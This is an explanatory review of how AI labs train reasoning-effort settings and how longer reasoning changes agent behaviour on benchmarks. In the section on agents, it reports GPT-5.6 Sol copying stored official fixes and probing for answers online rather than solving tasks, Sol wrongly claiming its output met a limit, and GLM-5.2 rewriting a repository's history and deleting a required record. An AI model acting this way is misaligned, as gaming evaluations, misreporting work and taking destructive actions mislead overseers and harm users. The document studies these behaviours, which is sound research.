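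Alibaba taught Qwen3 to switch reasoning on and off by training it on examples with and without reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the token budget, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to answer. Raschka notes that Alibaba did not train Qwen3 to answer from unfinished reasoning, and that the ability emerged from the mixed examples. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows scores rising smoothly with the budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

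That smooth rise is partly due to poor accuracy at small budgets. A small budget interrupts a model partway through its reasoning, and the gpt-oss models lost much of their accuracy this way in Carlon and colleagues' study. A family that uses a cut-off can therefore show a large gain from reasoning because the cut-off lowers its score at the low setting. NVIDIA tried to fix this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by training the model on reasoning cut at random points and paired with the original final answers.

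**DeepSeek-V4.** DeepSeek trained separate models for its different reasoning modes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes giving each mode its own length penalty and context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. According to Raschka, the max mode had a smaller penalty and a longer window than the high mode. The max mode also has an instruction that begins by requiring the "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, recommends allowing up to 384,000 output tokens in both modes.

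DeepSeek then combined these specialists, along with others for subjects such as mathematics and coding, through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answer, and at each token a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training reduces the distance between the two:

loss = sum of (weight of teacher × distance between the student's and that teacher's probabilities)

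The distance is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. In this stage, the student learns how long to reason by imitating teachers that were trained with a length penalty, but receives none itself.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding work at several effort levels. According to Raschka, Moonshot first estimated a token budget for each problem. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer within the budget earned +1, a wrong one earned 0, and any answer over the budget earned −1. Moonshot trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to create high- and low-effort versions. It did this for all three kinds of work and merged the nine resulting specialists by distillation, as DeepSeek had.

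A budget of this kind creates different incentives from a per-token penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, 1,000 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.01, whereas under Moonshot's rule, a single token over budget changes the reward from +1 to −1. A model that is about to run out of tokens should therefore guess, since even a wrong answer gets a higher reward than one that goes over budget. But Moonshot sets a separate budget for each problem, so hard problems can get more tokens. The rewards for agent tasks differ from this simple rule, so the incentive to guess may not apply to Kimi agents.

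Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. The lab put a number for the desired effort in each system message and adjusted the per-token penalty to match. This is the closest published recipe to the calculation above, although the lab has not published the exact formula or the penalty values.

### When training weakens the response to effort

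Training can also reduce a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Moonshot found that training with a fixed token budget can make a model rely too heavily on short solutions. The model becomes cheaper to run but may stop improving when it is allowed more tokens.

For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot therefore used a method called Toggle, which alternates between training phases that require correct answers to stay within a length budget and phases that allow the usual maximum length. The budget for each problem is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers and applies only once the model solves that problem often enough. According to Raschka, Toggle cut token use by 25 to 30% in a test on an earlier Kimi model, with little change in scores. This result doesn't directly show that Toggle preserves more of the model's ability to gain from long reasoning than a fixed budget would.

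Training on very long reasoning can also make a model worse. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a teacher model that reasoned for a median of 82,000 tokens per problem at its default extra-high effort. In a pilot with 64 samples, the median fell to 16,000 tokens at medium effort and 20,000 at low effort, with no significant change in score. After the researchers fine-tuned a student model on 690 of the teacher's extra-high solutions, only 17% of the programs the student wrote compiled. They then continued with on-policy distillation from the same teacher at extra-high effort. The student's answers hit the length limit from the first update, and by the third update none of its programs compiled.

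Switching both teacher and student to medium effort slowed the growth in reasoning length but did not stop it. The student's median length still doubled in four updates, from 23,800 tokens to 49,700. Only cutting the learning rate to a third, so that each update changed the model less, kept the length between 21,000 and 29,000 tokens. The student had learned to imitate the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning to finish. These were programming problems rather than agent runs, but an agent with a limited context window also needs to finish before it runs out of space.

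Knowing how a model was trained is not enough to predict how much it gains from extra reasoning. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data agents on company-scale workflows, includes Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both come from labs that trained effort specialists and merged them by distillation. Kimi gained 15.9 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while DeepSeek gained 3.8. DeepSeek scored 21.6 at low, 20.5 at high and 25.4 at its top setting. The models differ in size and many other ways, and DeepSeek may have changed its method after V4.

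### What the model knew before reinforcement learning

Experiments from 2025 suggest that pretraining partly determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. They used small open models and mostly mathematics problems, and they measured gains from training, not from raising an effort setting. They are still useful because researchers changed one part of the training and observed the result, which outsiders cannot do with GPT or Claude.

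Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same reinforcement learning to train two models with about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends more often than Llama. To test whether these behaviors mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions that contained them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked nearly as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the same behaviors. Examples whose reasoning was replaced with placeholder text of the same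 length didn't help, so longer reasoning alone was not enough.

*OctoThinker* (2025), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, made the change earlier in training. They continued Llama's pretraining on 200 billion tokens rich in mathematics, then on 20 billion more that emphasized worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models closed most of the gap with Qwen2.5 models of similar size. Long worked examples deepened the models' reasoning but could also make them wordy and destabilize later training, much as very long demonstrations did in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*.

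Both studies used Qwen as the standard for success, but other work from 2025 gave reasons to be careful about that. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and giving random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama models or for OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI.

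Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something that Qwen could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, which was reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Qwen often did this, and its answers were more accurate when it did. The share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training, even with random rewards.

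Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions in pretraining, a problem known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each question, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorized, training with correct rewards produced steady improvement, but training with random rewards did not.

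Useful habits and memorized questions may both have contributed to Qwen's gains. Memorization is less of a worry for Gandhi and colleagues' result, since they measured success on a number game and changed Llama's performance by changing its habits. It is a serious problem when an old public benchmark is the evidence that Qwen gains more from reasoning, because longer reasoning might give the model more chances to recall an answer.

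Differences in the habits models have before post-training probably matter less among current models, because labs no longer rely on a base model happening to check its own work. Raschka reports that Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training with examples from other labs' open models, including Kimi K2.5. Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama in a similar way. Small models can also learn directly from large ones. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 55.0% to 74.4%.

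### Do stronger base models need less written reasoning?

A model that has learned more in pretraining may be able to answer directly questions that a weaker one has to work through in writing. If so, extra reasoning should help strong models less, and the flat curves of some Claude models could be a sign of strength.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) support the first part of this idea in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, where they found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps improves closely in step with pretraining. But a model that needs fewer tokens to reach a given score doesn't necessarily gain less from extra tokens. A stronger model may solve the easy tasks at once and use the extra tokens on tasks that a weaker model couldn't begin.

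OpenAI's two open models offer a fairly clean comparison because they have the same effort levels and similar training but very different sizes. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b about 21 billion. The table uses OpenAI's published scores.

| Benchmark | 120b, low → high | Gain, in points | 20b, low → high | Gain, in points | Odds ratios, 120b and 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
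| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 50.4 → 92.5 | 42.1 | 37.1 → 91.7 | 54.6 | 12 and 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 47.9 → 62.4 | 14.5 | 37.4 → 60.7 | 23.3 | 1.8 and 2.6 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 49.4 → 67.8 | 18.4 | 35.0 → 54.8 | 19.8 | 2.2 and 2.3 |
| Tau-Bench Airline (customer service) | 42.6 → 49.2 | 6.6 | 32.0 → 38.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 and 1.3 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 24.0 → 44.4 | 20.4 | 16.6 → 34.2 | 17.6 | 2.5 and 2.6 |
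| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2 → 14.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 → 10.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 and 2.8 |

The smaller model gained clearly more on mathematics and software repair, where high effort brought it almost level with the larger one. On the other four benchmarks, the two models' odds of success rose by similar factors. On the expert questions, the larger model gained more. Size therefore affected the gain from extra reasoning on some tasks, but the stronger model did not generally gain less.

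The smaller model also peaked at medium reasoning effort on Tau-Bench Airline, scoring 42.6% compared with 38.0% at high. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so this drop could easily be noise.

The benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend more on what a task requires than on the model's strength alone. DeepSeek found that V4 Flash, when given a larger reasoning budget, came fairly close to the larger V4 Pro on reasoning problems but remained behind on knowledge tests and the most difficult agent tasks. Before any post-training, Pro already answered 55.2% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30.1% for Flash.

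Tools can reduce the gain from extra reasoning by raising the score at low effort, as a stronger base model can. With tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 72.9% on AIME 2025 at low effort and 97.9% at high effort, a gain of 25 points, compared with 42 points without tools.

Closed models show no simple pattern either. On *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scored well above GPT-6 Sol at every setting, but they gained similar amounts between the low and extra-high settings (18.5 and 17.3 points, respectively). On SWE-Serve, the smallest GPT-5.6 model gained the most, but the middle one gained much less than the largest. A strong base may still explain part of Claude Opus 5's flat curve on SWE-Serve, but not Claude Sonnet 5's small gain.

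### What the closed labs have not disclosed

OpenAI has not published how it trained the effort settings in GPT-5.6. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined length penalties in reinforcement learning with examples of different lengths, but calls this an educated guess based on gpt-oss. The public guides to Claude and Gemini describe what their settings do, but not the rewards, penalties or training examples behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't disclose how long their models' training attempts could run, or how many of those attempts were agent tasks.

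Several plausible explanations for the differences between families therefore remain guesses. OpenAI may have varied the training penalty per token more between reasoning settings than Anthropic did, which would fit the large increases in reasoning that Kryukov and colleagues measured. Longer training attempts at the top setting or fine-tuning on longer examples would produce the same increases.

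Anthropic warns that the effort setting affects everything Claude writes, which suggests that it trained Claude on the length of whole runs, including tool calls. But it could equally have trained Claude only on the length of its reasoning and found that the rest of its output changed too. Claude Opus 5's high scores at low effort could come from better pretraining or from careful training at that setting, and either would leave less to gain at max effort.

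Gemini's results are also ambiguous. Gemini 3.8 Flash does respond to effort at the lower end, since its Argo-Bench score rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, but it scored 26.2 at high. Google may have trained the top two effort levels with nearly the same penalty for length, or the model may not have learned to benefit from reasoning beyond the medium level. The 3% increase in reasoning per step on the Rails tickets favors the first explanation, but a model that hadn't learned to benefit from more reasoning might also have stopped early.

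## How extra reasoning changes what agents do

A higher effort setting changes an agent's actions as well as the length of its thinking. At higher effort, agents check their work more, often take more steps, and sometimes search for an existing answer. Some of these changes help an agent solve its task, some only raise its score, and a few do harm.

### More checking and longer runs

The broadest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared effort settings in eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Two of their four benchmarks consisted of single questions, 30 in competition mathematics and 198 in graduate-level science. The other two tested agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

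The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the agents' steps in runs on 30 tasks from each agent benchmark. The labels included planning a check, running it, and confirming that a result matched expectations. On the software tasks, all eight models checked their work more at the highest labeled setting than at the lowest. They did so even on tasks they passed at both settings and tasks they failed at both, so many of the extra checks didn't change the result. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

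More checking makes runs longer. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Each call includes everything that came before as input, so input costs alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

More effort doesn't add turns to every kind of run, however. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, studied Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible. With more effort, the model took more turns on SWE-bench Verified. In simulated customer service, the number of turns hardly changed, and the model thought longer between roughly the same actions. The type of task also affected what the extra reasoning was about. Checking grew most in software repair, looking things up in customer service, and interpreting results in two tests of general tool use.

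Kimi's average success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, but max effort brought no measurable improvement beyond that. An AI judge classed about a third of the reasoning at max as removable, for example because it repeated something already in the prompt, but the rest looked sensible.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs the text that such a judge marks as removable. As Kimi worked on SWE-bench Verified, they deleted repetition and padding from its reasoning at each turn and had it choose its next action again. Deleting 41% of the reasoning left the success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%. Deleting all of it lowered the rate to 73.0%.

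The models that Sun and colleagues tested also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When effort rose from low to medium, Inkling solved 21 new science questions but failed all four attempts at five it had previously solved. In published results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with four runs per task at each setting, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks between high and xhigh but lost 12, failing all four xhigh runs on each. Chance alone would produce about as many reversals, so the study provides much stronger evidence that effort changes how agents work than that it makes particular tasks harder.

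### Longer runs with reasoning off

Turning reasoning off can also make runs longer. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern. With reasoning off, it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its visible replies and tool calls as it did at low effort, both on SWE-bench Verified and in a simulated shop. It used more of that visible text to interpret tool results, which it did mostly in its reasoning when reasoning was on. At low effort, it used fewer tokens overall and succeeded slightly more often.

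The measured gain from reasoning can therefore depend heavily on the baseline. On a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, Inkling solved 43% of tasks with reasoning off, 25% at low effort and 55% at max effort. The gain at max effort was 11 points over reasoning off and 30 points over low effort.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects, where programmers have already made the change the agent is supposed to make. The original test environment included each project's change history, which sometimes contained the real fix, so an agent could find and copy it.

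Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the stored fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task at xhigh, Sol wrote its own repair, then searched the project's history and found the official fix. It replaced its own file with the official one, ran the tests and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. With reasoning off, it had solved the same task from the description and the code, at about a fifth of the cost.

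The researchers then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to approved sources of software packages. Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its score at low effort. Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low.

The table shows each model's score at its lowest and highest reasoning settings in both environments.

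| Model | Original, lowest → highest | Gain, in points | Corrected, lowest → highest | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 45 | 47.7% → 56.8% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 16 | 50.0% → 61.4% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 16 | 59.1% → 59.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 25 | 56.8% → 50.0% | −7 |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 48 | 25.0% → 54.5% | 30 |
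| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 27 | 54.5% → 70.5% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 25 | 54.5% → 72.7% | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 (from high) | 65.9% → 70.5% | 5 | 54.5% → 43.2% | −11 |

Seven of the models have a low reasoning setting. In the original environment, they succeeded in 156 of 308 attempts at that setting and 245 at their highest settings. In the corrected environment, they succeeded in 153 at the low setting and 187 at the highest. Their average gain from reasoning therefore fell from 29 percentage points to 11.

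Copying may not account for all of that difference. Blocking the internet also prevents legitimate research, and rejected lookups use up part of an agent's budget. But the corrected environment barely changed the total at low effort, which suggests it didn't make the tasks much harder in general.

Claude Sonnet 5 also appeared to gain more from reasoning effort than Sol did in the original environment, but neither gained anything in the corrected one. With 44 tasks run once each, any single gain in the table could be off by as much as 20 points. Online lookups can't explain the GPT-5.6 models' large gains on SWE-Serve, because Williams and colleagues blocked such lookups in the main test.

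A model can also retrieve an answer from memory, which no change to the environment will prevent. On SWE-bench Verified, Zeng and colleagues saw Kimi K3 repeatedly write out what it identified as the project's original fix and later abandon it. This happened at nearly the same rate in every harness they tried.

### When checking raises success

There is good evidence that checking can help. Llama improved after Gandhi and colleagues taught it to check and backtrack. Checking may also have helped GPT-5.6 Luna improve on the Rails tickets, since Luna ran many more tests at max effort.

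How much a check helps depends on how reliable it is. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when something can reliably evaluate the results, and may otherwise just amplify mistakes. An agent's own checks are often not reliable enough. In one Terminal-Bench task, Sol reported at its highest effort setting that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's grader found that it didn't. Sol passed the same task at low effort. In another task, which involved cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at max effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

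Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's grader as a reliable check in a method they call naïve laddering. The agent first tries a task at its lowest reasoning setting. If the grader rejects the result, the agent starts again at its highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17%. All eight models solved more tasks this way, though four cost more.

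Laddering could not score lower than the highest setting on these tasks, because the researchers calculated its score from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run had solved it. The DeepSWE results allow a fairer test because every policy gets two attempts. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
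|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Two attempts at xhigh effort solved the most tasks, but laddering came close for Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 at just over 60% of the price. Raising the effort of the second attempt added 54 points for Luna, 30 for Terra, 17 for Sol and 15 for Sonnet. By this measure, Sol is closer to Sonnet than to the smaller GPT models.

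Most users don't have a grader to check whether a task is finished. Letting the model choose its own effort setting after reading the task doesn't require a grader, but it did not consistently beat choosing a setting at random.

### Agents that tell users less

Extra thinking can also hurt an agent that has to work with a person. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested seven models as shop assistants, airline agents and phone assistants, with simulated users. One version of the test required the agent to call a "think" function before every reply or action. The table shows the agents' success in the shop test with and without this requirement, and how many replies of at least 150 tokens they sent per task in the shop and airline tests.

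| Model | Shop success, without → with thinking | Long replies, without → with thinking | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2% → 73.2% | 3.09 → 3.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0% → 68.1% | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% → 57.9% | 0.64 → 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% → 37.4% | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% → 66.4% | 1.24 → 0.40 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% → 53.9% | 1.30 → 1.03 | 0.15 |

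Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The seventh model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the largest effect at 0.75, but it was not tested with the think function.

One case shows how a shorter reply can cause a failure. A user wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose, but nothing else. The shop could cancel only whole orders, and the hose was part of a larger one. The agent without the thinking step explained this, and the user decided to keep the order. The agent with the thinking step asked the user to confirm the cancellation without explaining it, and the user confirmed.

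Li and colleagues argue that thinking makes agents fail because they share less information. This explanation fits the results for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but not Gemini, which lost by far the most successes even though its long replies barely changed. The study may also overstate how much less the agents shared. It used GPT-4.1 to count the pieces of information in each conversation. In a sample of 20 conversations with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1's counts showed a drop of about 32%, while a human expert's showed a drop of about 20%.

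The effect also depends on how the agent is made to think. In another version of the test, the prompt required agents to write a thought before each action. The results were mixed, with GPT-5 gaining 2 points on the shop tasks and Qwen losing 32. This required thought lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 6 points, but in OpenAI's own tests on the same kind of shop tasks, the model gained 18 points when its effort setting was raised from low to high.

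The researchers also tried a prompt telling agents to "disclose as much information as possible" to the user. It raised average success across the shop and airline tasks by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for Gemini and 2.9 for DeepSeek. They describe this as a remedy for withdrawn agents, but tested it only on agents without the forced thinking step. The result suggests that sharing more information helps a little, but leaves open whether the prompt would undo the harm from thinking.

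### Planning only, or thinking at every step

An agent can also reason in only some parts of its work. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, tested this with Qwen3 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and calculation. One model took turns acting as planner, web searcher, programmer and note-keeper. The researchers compared runs with thinking off, on only for the planner, and on for every role. They also tested each model without tools. The table converts their percentages into correct answers out of 165.

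| Qwen3 model | No tools, thinking off → on | Tools, thinking off | Tools, planner only | Tools, every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 16 → 18 | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| 4B | 10 → 15 | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 8B | 10 → 10 | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| 14B | 12 → 15 | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| 32B | 16 → 21 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 64 → 79 | 137 | 135 | 140 |

Compared with no thinking, planner-only thinking helped three of the five models, and thinking in every role hurt three. Żywot and colleagues conclude that unrestricted thinking often harms agents with tools. Their examples support this for individual questions, but the totals are almost identical, and many of the differences are only a few questions. A more cautious reading is that thinking helped these models when they had no tools but had no clear average effect when they did.

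The examples still show how thinking can go wrong in an agent. In one, the 32B model was asked for the smallest number of phone towers that would cover a row of houses. With thinking off, it wrote a short program and correctly answered three, but with thinking on, it skipped the program and answered zero.

Another question was about a book in a museum photograph and asked which military unit its author had joined in 1813. Without thinking, the 32B model found the answer in three searches. With thinking, it got sidetracked by the founder of a modern security company, searched for that person's military service in 1813, and used all 15 of its allowed tool calls without answering.

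Thinking also prevented some mistakes. One question asked how many thousand hours a marathon runner would need to cover the distance to the Moon. The 32B model answered 17,000 without thinking and 17, the correct answer, with thinking.

### Irrelevant details and familiar puzzles

An agent's prompt fills up with tool results, many of them irrelevant. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied how longer reasoning affects a model's ability to ignore irrelevant material, using single questions rather than agents. In a typical question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had (always two).

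Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the irrelevant material was probability statements, and to about 80% when it was computer code. In such failures, the written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 remained steady with the probability statements. With the code, it improved as it reasoned longer, although its overall accuracy there was lower.

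OpenAI's o-series models had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. o3 did better when questions contained more irrelevant statements. Gema and colleagues infer that o3 tried to solve the famous puzzle when it recognized it, and that the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize, but they couldn't read o3's reasoning to confirm this. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 also mistook these questions for the famous puzzles, and their accuracy fell with longer reasoning.

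In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Showing it the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this.

Some of the study's most dramatic results are less reliable. R1's accuracy on the counting questions fell from 70% to 30%, but this compares the shortest and longest of five answers to each question, and confusion can cause a long answer rather than result from it. The decline in Opus 4 is better evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

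OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 behaves. Later studies have found related problems in other settings. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with better results on customer-service tasks without distracting text, but worse results when such text was present. It also ranked answers by length, so it has the same weakness as the R1 comparison. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), turning thinking on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring stray instructions in a reference text, while some larger models benefited.

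### Which habits differ between families

Heavier checking is the most general of these changes, since it appeared in all eight models from six labs that Sun and colleagues studied. Agents differ much more in how they fail at low effort, which can affect how much they gain from reasoning.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to try each tool to learn what it did. Each episode had five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. In the harder version, a quarter of the tools swapped names between tasks. With 20 episodes per setting, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of episodes completed from 10% to 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 60% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.

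At low effort, Gemini quit early in all 18 episodes it failed. Claude never quit, and ran out of actions in all eight of its failures. Extra reasoning therefore helped the models in different ways, by keeping Gemini from giving up and by reducing the number of actions Claude wasted on tools it had already tried. Gemini's gain was twice as large as Claude's, but Claude started at 60% and could have gained at most 40 points.

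Neither model found the efficient way to deal with the swapped names. Suppose that A used to read files, B listed them and C tested the network. An agent that wants to read a file calls A, and finds that it now tests the network. That tool used to be called C, so the agent calls C, which now lists files. The listing tool used to be called B, so the agent calls B and finds the tool it wants. Following the chain takes at most six extra calls in this benchmark. Each task needs four tools and seven of the 28 change names, so the expected number of extra calls is:

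(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25

Here C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n, and the part in parentheses is the chance that at least one of the four needed tools was renamed. At high effort, Gemini used about 24 extra actions per task and Claude about 32. After finding a renamed tool, Claude tried the next name in the chain 14.0% of the time at low effort and 14.1% at high, slightly more often than random choice would (10.6%). In this case, more reasoning improved Claude's search without leading it to a better strategy.

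The tendency to quit early also varies within model families. Across the benchmark's scrambled conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro quit in every episode it failed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never quit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 quit in about half of its failures, and Claude Sonnet 5 quit in 2.5% of its failures.

Models from the same family may respond more similarly to prompts about reasoning than models from different families. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found no single prompt that reliably balanced thinking and tool use in every family. When told to make at least 50 tool calls, Claude models shifted from reasoning toward action. Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often made empty tool calls until they reached 50.

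## How time limits, token caps and harnesses change the gain

Test conditions can create a gain from reasoning, hide it or reverse it. Under a time limit, an agent that thinks longer before each action may take fewer actions. Long reasoning can also use up the tokens a tester allows for a response, and some harnesses discard the reasoning after every turn.

### Repairing networks in 25 minutes

Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, gave coding agents 42 damaged neural networks to repair. Another agent had planted two or three bugs in each network by moving, reordering or changing the sign of at most 3% of its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The repairing agent had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times. It could edit weights but not retrain the network, and nobody told it that anything was wrong. The score is the share of lost performance that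 the agent wins back:

recovery = (repaired − damaged) / (original − damaged)

If the bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and the agent brings it back to 49%, the agent has recovered 63% of the lost accuracy. A repair that makes the network worse scores below zero. A problem counts as solved at 75% recovery. Fixing any one bug recovers less than 20%, so an agent sees little improvement after a correct first repair and must keep going.

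In the main test, Faro and colleagues ran 19 models at their highest effort settings. They then ran seven of these models at lower settings on nine of the problems, with two trials per problem (four for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium). The table shows average recovery.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Change, lowest to highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% | +12 points |
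| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% | +8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% | +4 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 46% | 50% | +1 point |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% | −1 point |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33% | 37% | 31% | 25% | −8 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32% | 20% | 22% | not offered | −10 points |

Each setting had 18 trials, so one trial going from no repair to full repair raises the average by 5.6 points. Every change in the last column except Sonnet's is smaller than the effect of two such trials. Sonnet's gain is also more believable because none of its 72 trials solved a problem, so the gain came from better partial repairs rather than one or two lucky successes. Carbon's high score at low effort came mostly from two problems.

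In a larger test on all 42 problems, Neon recovered 37% at medium and 28% at xhigh. The gap was about as wide on the 33 problems that the smaller test left out. Yet Neon solved the problem in slightly more trials at xhigh (24 of 84) than at medium (22). Recovery was still lower at xhigh partly because some edits made the networks worse. Neon's average recovery at that setting was −11% on the 12 networks that handled neither language nor image classification.

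### Two hours instead of 25 minutes

More time made a much bigger difference than more effort. Faro and colleagues gave three models 5, 25 or 120 minutes on the same nine problems, always at xhigh effort.

| Model | Recovery, 5 min | 25 min | 120 min | Median network runs, 25 → 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% | 14 → 93 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% | 28 → 116 |
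| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% | 29 → 303 |

At 25 minutes Sol recovered twice as much as Neon, and at two hours Neon was 18 points ahead.

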